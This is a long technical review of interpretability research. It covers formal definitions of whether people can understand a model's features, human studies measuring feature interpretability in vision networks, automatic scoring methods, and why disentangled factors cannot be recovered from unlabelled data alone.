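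Disentanglement is not always necessary. Suppose the two factors are a disc's horizontal and vertical position instead of its size and brightness. The formula for Code B now gives the position along axes tilted by 45 degrees, which most people can picture. Marconato and colleagues allow for this by letting the player name a whole block of numbers at once, here "position". Numbers within a block may mix if the person can follow how, but different blocks must stay separate. A rotation of the coordinates is therefore allowed, but a more complicated distortion of the plane may not be, even if it is reversible. Putting "nose shape" and "sky colour" in one block would also make the game much harder. Whether a person can follow a given transformation depends on their knowledge and mental limits, so this has to be tested in experiments with people.

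### When one concept moves another

The game is easiest when turning one knob doesn't change the others. The concepts can still be correlated. If most discs in a collection are either big and bright or small and dim, someone who only watches the display will see both numbers of Code A change together, but turning the size knob separates them. In practice there are rarely any knobs, so researchers collect or construct examples labelled with the concepts and look for matches. Correlations in the examples can then mislead them.

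Some concepts also affect others. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so turning the temperature knob also turns the colour knob. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the machine has one number for temperature in Celsius, one for Fahrenheit and one for colour. Turning up the temperature changes all three, so the player can't yet tell which to call "colour". Changing only the colour, as a coat of paint would, changes only the colour number. Setting both knobs at once shows that each number follows its own concept. Marconato and colleagues argue that block alignment is still enough for the game to succeed, as long as not too many factors change at a time. But the player needs more turns and has to know that heat affects colour.

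So far the player has only turned their own knobs. If they change the machine's temperature number directly, they may expect the colour number to change too. It won't if the machine's computation has no link from temperature to colour, so the names don't let the player predict the effect of the change, even though both are correct. Ruling this out requires a *causal abstraction*, in which changing a concept and then translating the result into the machine's terms gives the same answer as translating the change and then making it inside the machine.

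Alignment does not guarantee understanding either, because people can be inattentive, confused or overloaded. It also doesn't have to be perfect, since people communicate successfully even when they mean slightly different things by the same words. A model that sorts apples by ripeness only needs alignment on the concepts, and perhaps the values, that its explanations mention, so it needs "red" but may never need "blue".

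Alignment is also separate from *faithfulness*. Concepts extracted from a network to explain it can match a person's perfectly and still misrepresent what the network computes. But alignment makes faithfulness easier to achieve. If the network's own numbers already match a person's ℓ yes-or-no concepts, changing each concept once is enough to find which number matches it. Otherwise, Marconato and colleagues estimate that relating the numbers to the concepts might take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, which for 20 concepts means about a million instead of 20.

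### Two routes to the same answer

The requirement that two routes end in the same place can also serve as a definition of interpretability without any causal model. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), a model m is interpretable to a person if there is a translation τ into the person's terms such that

r(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x

where r is the person's own reasoning. On the left, we translate the input and let the person work out the answer. On the right, we run the model and translate its answer. Mathematicians say that such a diagram *commutes*.

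In the paper's example, the objects are the digits 0 and 1, some of them red, and the model receives two numbers. We translate the first as "one", the second as "red" and the output as "even". Given (0, 0), the model outputs 1, which translates to "even". A person who is told the translated input, "not one, not red", concludes that the digit is 0 and also answers "even". If the person's answer matches the model's translated output for every digit, the model is interpretable to that person under that translation. If they match only for some digits, it is partly interpretable.

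The definition excludes careless translations. If a translation renders both 0 and 1 as "one", the person can't tell the digits apart and will get some answers wrong. But any function is interpretable in principle, because one only has to find a suitable τ and r, much as scientists form hypotheses about an unknown process. Code B passes, for example, since the translation may include the arithmetic that recovers size and brightness. The definition sets no limit on how long a person may take or how hard the translation may be, and according to the paper, "not all interpretable functions can be easily understood by all users".

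Barbiero and colleagues then restrict the translation. They define a concept as a set of descriptions and a set of objects, where the objects are exactly those that fit all the descriptions and the descriptions are exactly those true of all the objects. A translation is *sound* if it changes the words but keeps the same objects, so "red" may become the Latin *rubrum* but not *unum* ("one"). Under this rule, Code B would need a word for whatever makes u high, and English has no word for "big or bright enough in total".

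Concepts also make it possible to check the definition. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Contrary to the paper, that is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is still far too many to test. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain all the picture's information about the answer, which is the sufficiency condition from information theory, a person has only 1,024 combinations to check.

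Even with a sound translation, a person can simulate a model perfectly and still be wrong about what its features mean. Suppose the model accepts a disc when s + b > 0. Someone who swaps the labels "size" and "brightness" will still predict every decision correctly, because the sum is the same in either order. The paper gives a version with digits, in which the components labelled with the Latin words for "zero" and "one" have each other's meanings and the diagram still commutes. This is called a *reasoning shortcut*. Only extra information can expose it, such as a probe trained on labelled examples or a single turn of the size knob.

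### Limits on what a person can handle

A follow-up by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, calls the ability to predict a model's output "essential (but not enough)". It makes the commuting diagram one of four requirements. The model must also discard irrelevant information, use concepts with the same meanings the person gives them, and take a form the person can reason about. For instance, if a person can only reason in linear terms, the model must be linear.

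*The Standard Interpretable Model* defines interpretability for a "bounded formal user", someone with a fixed vocabulary, a way to judge how far each word applies to an object, and limited time. The definition has three premises, each with a test.

- Concepts must have shared meanings. If the person judges one object to be bigger than another, the model's "size" score must agree. Calling u "size" fails this test, because a disc with s = 1 and b = −2 is bigger than the average disc but has a lower u.
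- The output must depend only on shared concepts. Anything that leaves the concepts unchanged, such as a new background, must leave the output unchanged.
- The model must combine the concepts in a way the person can handle. No one can use a rule with a thousand conditions, even if every condition is clear.

The test for the second premise is whether the output's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most, lies in the space spanned by the concepts' gradients. For a single output, the violation is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside this space, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Suppose a model outputs s + b + t, where s, b and t are the disc's size, brightness and texture, and the person shares only the concepts of size and brightness. The gradient is (1, 1, 1), with squared length 3. Texture accounts for 1 of the 3, so the violation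 is 1/3.

The test for the third premise depends on what the person can handle. A linear function's value at any point is the average of its values at equal distances on either side. The rule s + b has this property, but the rule s² does not, because the average of (s + d)² and (s − d)² is s² + d², not s². Someone limited to linear rules therefore could not be expected to follow the rule s².

These additions rule out much of what the 2025 definition wrongly allowed. They also show why readable words may not be an explanation. When Barbiero and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5 write out its reasoning before an answer, the violation of the second premise was consistently above 0.8. The test only covers small changes around each input, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone completely rewrote the reasoning. But the result suggests that a person reading the text would learn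 little about what was driving the next word.

Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 labelled concepts, did much better. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them. But 500 concepts are still hard for a person to inspect or combine, and the predictions got worse when only 16 could stay active. A person could know what each of the 500 concepts means and when it responds, and still be unable to simulate the model.

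### A doctor, a patient and a feature without a name

Suppose a model for reading tissue samples has a feature that rises when abnormal cells are "intraepithelial", meaning confined to the tissue's surface layer. Marconato and colleagues point out that the word may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient. In their framework, the same feature can be aligned with the doctor's concepts but not with the patient's. The patient lacks the concept, so telling them its name doesn't help until they learn what it refers to.

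The patient can meet the commuting definition more easily. Suppose someone teaches them that whenever the feature is on, the model recommends surgery. They can translate its value as "the light is on", apply the rule and get the model's answer every time. The diagram commutes, yet the patient can't look at a new sample and predict whether the light will come on. Requiring translations to be sound rules out this case only if "the light is on" has to pick out samples that the patient can recognise. *The Standard Interpretable Model* is clearer here because its first premise requires the person to judge how far a concept applies to an object, which the patient can't do for tissue samples. The patient would need a different vocabulary, and perhaps a coarser explanation.

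The opposite case is a feature that people recognise but can't name. *ConEx* (2026) describes a study with 58 participants that measures these abilities separately. Participants see a picture with one concept highlighted and choose the best match from five candidates. They also say whether they recognise each candidate, and describe those they recognise in one or two words. The researchers then compare the descriptions, which should be similar for the same concept and differ between concepts. A feature could do well on matching but badly on descriptions if everyone sees the pattern but calls it something different.

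A player can still win the name transfer game with such a feature. A player who can tell when the property increases can match it to a number and call it "feature 7", which is only a label for a concept the player already has. By the 2025 definition, however, the feature isn't yet a concept. If no available description fits exactly these pictures, then the descriptions true of all of them are also true of other pictures, so the set of descriptions and the set of pictures don't determine each other. Adding one invented word to the vocabulary solves the problem. The test in *The Standard Interpretable Model* also needs a symbol, but after that it uses only the person's ranking of examples.

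Lacking a name for a feature is therefore a smaller obstacle than lacking the concept. The missing name matters most when one person wants to tell another about the feature. Barbiero and colleagues note that people can communicate "red" with the word or by pointing to something red. If a feature has no name, people can communicate it only by pointing.

### Can a definition for one person be general?

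All three frameworks make interpretability relative to a person, which invites the objection that they can't support a general method, because little of the work could be reused if every new person needed a new definition, a new set of labels and perhaps a new model. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) stresses that two users may understand the same concept differently and a third may not know it. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* reports Zhou and Danks's argument that engineers, users and the people a system affects have different goals, and that there are no clear criteria for measuring interpretability against those goals.

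Barbiero and colleagues reply that the person is a parameter of the theory. Changing the premises about the person gives a different but consistent theory of interpretability, much as changing Euclid's postulates gives a different geometry. The procedure that turns premises into tests stays the same. Once the premises are fixed, whether a model satisfies them can be determined mathematically, without a user study. User studies are for choosing the premises and deciding how to present the results.

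This reply is logically valid. Usable information is also relative to a class of readers, and it can still be measured. But a doctor is harder to specify than a class of linear classifiers, because someone has to find out which concepts she has, how she applies them and how many she can combine. In the experiments on small language models, an automatic process supplied the concepts, and in the test of redness the standard was the known strength of the colour, so neither shows that the premises describe a real person.

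Finding out whether a person understands a representation also takes substantial effort. Marconato and colleagues consider crowd workers impractical for subjects such as medical diagnosis, and warn that labels gathered from online sources or language models may omit a concept or blend several meanings. They suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from that person, or asking the person only about the concepts that fit worst. The second approach requires estimating how well each concept fits before all the labels have been collected, and they leave open how to do this.

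## How experiments measure whether people understand features

Experiments usually test one kind of understanding at a time, such as naming a feature or predicting its response, and most have used networks that classify photographs. An early method, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), needed people mainly to supply labels. It compared each unit of an image network with a fixed list of more than a thousand concepts. A unit here is one detector that the network applies at every position in the image, so its activations form a coarse map. The concepts came from image collections in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel.

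For each unit, Bau and colleagues kept only the regions with the top 0.5% of its activations. They then measured how well these regions overlapped with the marked regions for a concept, across all the pictures:

overlap score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the lamps cover 1,500, and 400 pixels are in both. The score is 400 / (1,000 + 1,500 − 400), or about 0.19. A unit counted as a "detector" for a concept if its score was above 0.04. This is a low bar, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. A layer's interpretability was the number of different concepts its units detected.

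This count reflects the difference between the two disc codes. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer. Like the rotation in the disc example, it lost no information, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

The automatic labels were less reliable than ones written by people. Crowd workers looked at the image patches that most activated a unit and said whether a label described most of them. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones for the deepest layer, and 37% and 82% for the first layer. A unit also counts as uninterpretable if its concept is missing from the list, even if the concept is obvious to a person. The workers only had to approve a label, which doesn't show that they could predict what the unit would do.

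### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict which images would activate units of GoogLeNet, an older image network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Without examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

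Experts did no better than laypeople, and participants did little better with units hand-picked for being easy to interpret than with random ones. But the researchers had taken the two test photographs from opposite extremes of each unit's range to give participants the best possible chance. They also wrote that they were "often surprised" that a participant had found the right image.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all of them.

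Those scores depended heavily on using extreme test images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations rather than the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so there was no sign that the milder images triggered a different kind of behaviour. People could recognise what a unit responded to most strongly, but they learned little from this about the rest of its behaviour.

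### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, let people change the representation themselves. Their models turned a short list of numbers into a picture or a curve, and each number had its own slider. Participants moved the sliders until their picture matched a target closely enough, and could skip a target after trying for 30 to 45 seconds. This resembles the name transfer game, except that the player adjusts the machine's controls instead of their own.

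When sliders controlled the true factors of simple shapes, such as size, rotation and position, people rebuilt 75% of the targets. They rebuilt 15% with an ordinary autoencoder, whose components mixed those factors, and 51% with a variational autoencoder, which partly separated them. For curves, the figures were 83%, 34% and 63%, in the same order. Each test had only 15 participants, but the large differences suggest that disentangling the factors helps people control a representation. One participant in a related study could tell what some sliders did but couldn't put it into words: "you know what you mean but there's not an agreed upon word for it".

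Ross and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice test, in which people looked at examples and judged whether a component's value was low, medium or high. On curves, people got 81% right for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors, though the researchers had expected the true factors to score higher. Participants could match pictures by eye without working out what the component meant. Some true factors were also confusing at their extremes, because a wave shifted by nearly a full cycle looks like one that hasn't moved.

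People can also match a target using sliders they don't understand. Those who couldn't understand the autoencoder moved one slider after another and watched whether the match improved. This was slow, so completion rates still differed between the models. In a version with handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues kept only participants who had rebuilt at least one of seven targets. With ten sliders, 88% of participants did so for the best model, which had separate controls for the digit and its style, but only 42% did for the autoencoder. The reported completion rates, 71% and 35%, leave out the other participants, so they probably understate the gap. The method also needs a model that can generate pictures, and ten sliders already frustrated people, so it would be hard to use on a dictionary with thousands of features.

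### Right answers without understanding

In the two-image test, people can get the answer by elimination. If a unit's strongest images show fish and its weakest show dogs, a participant can choose the new photograph of a fish without knowing whether the unit responds to scales, fins or water. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by taking the weak examples from the same categories as the strong ones. They used the test to compare single neurons with entries of a learned dictionary in two older networks.

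| Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In both networks, people did better with dictionary entries than with neurons. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 when people saw dictionary entries, but the two were not significantly different when people saw neurons. A comparison of networks can therefore depend on which features people see. The researchers also looked through the trials and saw signs that matching categories had only partly removed the shortcut.

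In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much the shortcut could raise scores. They repeated Zimmermann and colleagues' test on two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carried little or no information about what the unit detects, so without the shortcut people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), so seeing what a unit did not respond to was sometimes enough to answer correctly.

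In the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, putting ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, while ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. As shares of those maximums, the gains are 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. The control is good evidence that the original test couldn't rank these networks, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

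### Pointing and describing

The 2026 study replaced the choice between two images with tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. It covers six vision transformers, networks that split a picture into patches and process them together. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that people use to build other systems. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. ViT-S is the smallest, and the other five are about the same size.

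Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract thousands of features from each model's last layer. They picked one photograph from each of 559 broad classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each photograph, they took the three features that mattered most to each model's classification. The same feature often mattered for several photographs, so they ended up with between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. They then did one of two tasks.

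- In the *localizability* task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active.
- In the *semanticity* task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

Clicks need a common scale, because some features respond to a small spot and others to half the picture. Let p be the share of the new photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the same share for a pixel with the average value. The score is

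s = 0.5 · p / p_μ if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise

The coldest pixel scores 0, an average one 0.5 and the hottest 1. Suppose someone clicks on a pixel that is hotter than 60% of the pixels in the picture. If the feature is spread out, with p_μ = 0.5, the click scores 0.6. If the feature is concentrated in one spot, with p_μ = 0.8, the same click misses the spot and scores 0.375.

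The 0.5 that Colin and colleagues call the chance level is the score of an average pixel, which is not always the average score of random clicks. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.5 for the spread-out feature and 0.35 for the concentrated one. Someone who always clicks on the main object might also beat 0.5 without understanding the feature. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Borowski and colleagues' experiment allows this subtraction because it included a condition without examples. Doing the same for localizability would require some people to click without seeing any examples.

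The descriptions received two scores. For *plausibility*, CLIP rated how well a description matched patches cut from the nine photographs where the feature was most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. For *agreement*, a language model measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature matched in meaning.

### Capable models were not easier to understand

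The table gives each model's median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100.

| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
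| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement, although the foundation models classify ImageNet more accurately. Across the six models, localizability had a correlation of −0.48 with classification accuracy, −0.54 with accuracy at marking out objects and regions, and 0.12 with accuracy at telling which patches belong to the same object. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with only six models a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.8 in either direction to be significant, so more capable models could still be somewhat harder to understand. The results count against the hope that more capable models will automatically be easier to understand.

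*Locality*, meaning how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the picture, did predict interpretability. Colin and colleagues measured it with an index that is 0 if a heatmap is uniform and 1 if all the activity is in one pixel. The index had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a concentrated feature gives people something definite to look at. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, also scored 8.6 points higher on localizability than DINOv2.

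Some of this correlation may come from the method, since the same kind of heatmap determined the locality index, the scores for clicks and the patches given to CLIP. Of the three measures, agreement is the least affected by this because it compares only people's words. Models that grouped broad categories as people do also tended to be easier to interpret, but this was significant on only one of two datasets.

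People's average confidence was highest for DINOv2 among the six models, but DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement. A researcher who chose a model by how clear its features seemed could therefore have picked one of the hardest to interpret.

Heatmaps only estimate where a feature is active. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using a second heatmap method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The advantage of supervised training in localizability is therefore less certain than it appears from the main scores.

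The result held up better for plausibility. CLIP was both one of the tested models and the default judge of the descriptions, so the researchers also tried six other judges. ViT-S and ViT-B beat all four foundation models under every judge, and SigLIP's features ranked last when SigLIP was the judge. CLIP's rank did depend on the judge, falling from third to fifth when another model, BLIP, scored the descriptions.

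All of these features came from the last layer and mattered for classifying ImageNet photographs. This selection may favour models trained to name objects, and the ranking could differ for other layers or for medical scans.

### What automatic scores can replace

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants in the two-image test with a program. It uses an image-similarity model tuned to human judgements. For each test image q, it computes

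Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong examples − average similarity to the weak examples

If q⁺ is the correct image and q⁻ the other one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

P(correct) = σ( α [ Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. A unit's score is the average over 20 such choices.

The program is a good substitute for people on this test. Its average scores for whole models had a correlation of 0.98 with people's. For single units the correlation was 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allowed. The researchers then had the program pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed its predictions.

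It also made much larger comparisons possible. Across 835 models, those that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower interpretability scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The correlation across the six models in 2026 was similar, at −0.48, but that sample was too small to be conclusive. Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one network through training. Its score jumped during the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. They suspect the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

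But a program that imitates a test also has the test's flaws. The formula for Δ includes the weak examples, so the program can succeed by elimination, just as people can. Its scores also showed no systematic advantage for sparse autoencoders over a network's original units, whereas people in Colin and colleagues' 2024 experiments did better with dictionary entries than with neurons. The two studies used different dictionary methods, so these results may not truly conflict. The program also scored VGG16's neurons slightly higher than ResNet50's, while people found ResNet50 easier once they saw dictionary entries.

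To score features automatically in language models, a model usually writes descriptions of them and then tests those descriptions, as Gemini did for CosyVoice3's features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that a newer version costs about 150 times less than the original. A high score shows that a description is useful to a language model, but a person might find it too long or too technical to use.

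Each automatic score therefore needs its own comparison with people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) made this comparison for methods that explain a model's decisions, and found that the metrics computed without people did not reflect what mattered to people. Even when a score agrees with people's results, that agreement is shown only for the task they did. Barez and colleagues also propose measuring how many more of a model's errors people can fix with an explanation than without one, which neither the two-image test nor its automatic version measures.

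## Whether data alone determine one correct set of factors

Testing features on people would matter less if the features matched people's concepts from the start. Researchers have long hoped to learn such features from unlabelled data. Suppose a few factors generate the data, as size and brightness generate the pictures of discs. If a method recovered those factors and gave each its own component, people might recognise them straight away. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, give the example of pictures of three-dimensional objects, whose factors might be identity, position, scale, lighting and colour. This can work only if the data single out one set of factors and people understand those factors.

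### Factors and symmetries

Informally, a representation is disentangled if each component responds to at most one factor. This does not specify what counts as a factor or whether a factor may occupy several components. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) instead defines disentanglement in terms of transformations. In its example, an object on a grid can move one step up, down, left or right, reappearing at the opposite edge if it steps off the grid, and its colour can step around a circle of hues. These transformations form a *group*, which means that one can combine any two and undo any one. The group splits into three subgroups of horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. A code is disentangled with respect to this split if it divides into three blocks of numbers and each subgroup changes only its own block.

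The code must also reflect the transformations faithfully. If f turns a state w of the world into its code, then

f(g · w) = g · f(w) for every transformation g

so moving the object and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then moving the code. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) points out that this places no limit on how complicated the change to a block may be. A stricter, linear version requires each transformation to act as a matrix. For example, if the code stores hue as a point on a circle, every colour step is the same rotation.

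This definition settles some disputes, such as whether a disentangled code should have separate components for an object's rotation about three axes. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. The rotations therefore don't split into three independent subgroups, so the code has to keep orientation in a single block.

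But it doesn't determine which split to use. The changes to a disc can be split into resizing and brightening, or equally well into "bigger and brighter" and "bigger and dimmer". The rotated code, Code B, is disentangled with respect to the second split. Higgins and colleagues accept that a group may split in ways that mix colour with position. They call such splits possible but not natural, and leave open how to find the natural ones. They suggest that a system could learn more by acting on the world, since gravity, for instance, makes vertical moves different from horizontal ones.

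### How a β-VAE separates factors

The β-VAE tries to separate factors using only a collection of pictures. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), one of the models in the slider experiments. For each component i, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ. The model then draws zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from these noisy numbers. Training maximises

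L = E[ log p(x | z) ] − β D[ q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ]

The first term measures reconstruction, as the log of the probability that the decoder gives to the original picture. In the second term, q(z | x) is the distribution of the noisy code for picture x, p(z) is a set of independent standard Gaussians, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. For one component, it equals

½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² )

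This quantity is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a component with those values for every picture is pure noise. Changing them to μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 raises it to 0.82 nats (natural-log units of information). A component therefore carries information only if it improves reconstruction by more than β times this quantity. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A larger β means more compression here, whereas in the information bottleneck formula it meant keeping more information about the target.

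Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on pictures of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four components, while the β-VAE used two.

They explain that components line up with factors because factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. In a test on simple shapes, they gradually raised how much information the code could carry. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the type of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Different factors should therefore be stored with different precision. Since the encoder can set the noise only component by component, it benefits from giving each factor its own component. But this test supplied the model with the true factors, so it shows when each factor becomes worth storing and doesn't show that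 an encoder can find the factors in pictures.

This explanation fails for the disc codes when size and brightness should be encoded with equal precision. Their noise is then the same in every direction, so rotating the code changes neither term of the objective, and Code A and Code B get the same score. If size and brightness should be encoded with different precision, Code A scores better, because Code B would need noise that is correlated between its two components, which the encoder cannot produce. The choice between the codes therefore depends on how strongly each factor affects the pixels, not on whether people have a word for it. In the test on shapes, horizontal and vertical position always received equal shares of the information, so the argument gives no reason to prefer those axes to diagonal ones. One participant in Ross and colleagues' study found that two of a VAE's sliders moved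 the shape diagonally, which the participant found confusing.

A high penalty weight, β, can also remove a factor altogether. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes β-VAEs trained with β = 4 that did not encode the rotation of a cube. They reconstructed the cube as a cylinder of the right colour in the right place.

### Two machines that print the same pictures

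Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the factors cannot be recovered from data alone without further assumptions. The disc codes illustrate the main idea of the proof. Code B's pair (u, v) has the same distribution as Code A's pair (s, b), because the Gaussian density depends only on s² + b², which equals u² + v².

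Now suppose that one of two machines printed the pictures.

- The first machine draws s and b at random and prints a disc of size s and brightness b.
- The second machine draws u and v at random, computes s = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, and prints a disc of that size and brightness.

The first machine's factors are size and brightness. The second has one control that makes discs bigger and brighter and another that makes them bigger and dimmer. Both machines print every picture with the same probability, so no one could tell which machine made a set of pictures, even an infinite one. An unsupervised method receives only the pictures, so it has to treat both cases alike. If it outputs size and brightness, its code is disentangled for the first machine but entangled for the second. Rotating the first machine's factors by any other angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees gives another such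 machine, so there are infinitely many.

The full theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a density, even if their distribution isn't round. For example, the values of two uniform factors fill a square, which a simple rotation would tilt. But one can stretch each factor's scale until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The new values fill the same square evenly, and almost everywhere each one depends on both original factors.

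Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit. To do so, the method needs a built-in preference for certain solutions, and those solutions must be right for the data. For example, the β-VAE prefers to separate factors that differ in their effect on pixels.

### Twelve thousand models

To test how well such preferences work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six variants of the VAE, six strengths for each variant's extra penalty, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple pictures with known factors. They used the true factors to score how disentangled each model was. On average, the choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the variant and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, and because of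 it, a run with a bad strength often outscored a run with a good one.

This would be less of a problem if researchers could recognise the lucky runs without labels, but reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels did not reliably identify them. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing a variant and strength by their score in one setting and using them in another. With the same pictures and the same measure of disentanglement, but a new seed, the choice did at least as well as a random model 80.7% of the time. That fell to 59.3% on a different set of pictures, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too. Someone with unlabelled data and no known factors would be in roughly this last situation, where the choice is little better than chance.

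More disentangled models did not reliably need fewer labels for later tasks either. This is weaker evidence against disentanglement than it seems, because few of the models were reliably disentangled. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that a model can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

### Assumptions that fix the axes

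*Identifiability* means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the factors, up to trivial changes. If g turns the factors z into data and f is the encoder, then f(g(z)) = h(z), where h must belong to an agreed class of harmless changes. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, list several such classes. The strictest allows only reordering and rescaling, which leaves the nameable axes intact. A looser one allows any invertible linear map, so both disc codes count as correct. A claim of identifiability therefore means little unless the reader knows which class it refers to.

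**Linear mixtures of non-Gaussian factors.** Suppose the data are weighted sums of independent factors s and b, each uniform between −1 and 1. The pairs (s, b) fill a square, while the pairs (u, v) fill a diamond. When u is at its maximum of √2, v has to be 0, so u and v are not independent. *Independent component analysis*, which looks for independent components, can therefore reject them. It works if at most one factor is Gaussian. The stretching trick from the impossibility theorem isn't linear, so it doesn't apply here.

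When several microphones record overlapping speakers, each recording is close to a linear mixture of the voices. Most images are not linear mixtures, since moving an object doesn't add a fixed pattern to the pixels. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a laboratory light tunnel with both linear and nonlinear effects as a test. The camera's pixel values are nearly linear in the brightness of the coloured lights until the image overexposes. But two polarising filters dim the light by a factor that depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them.

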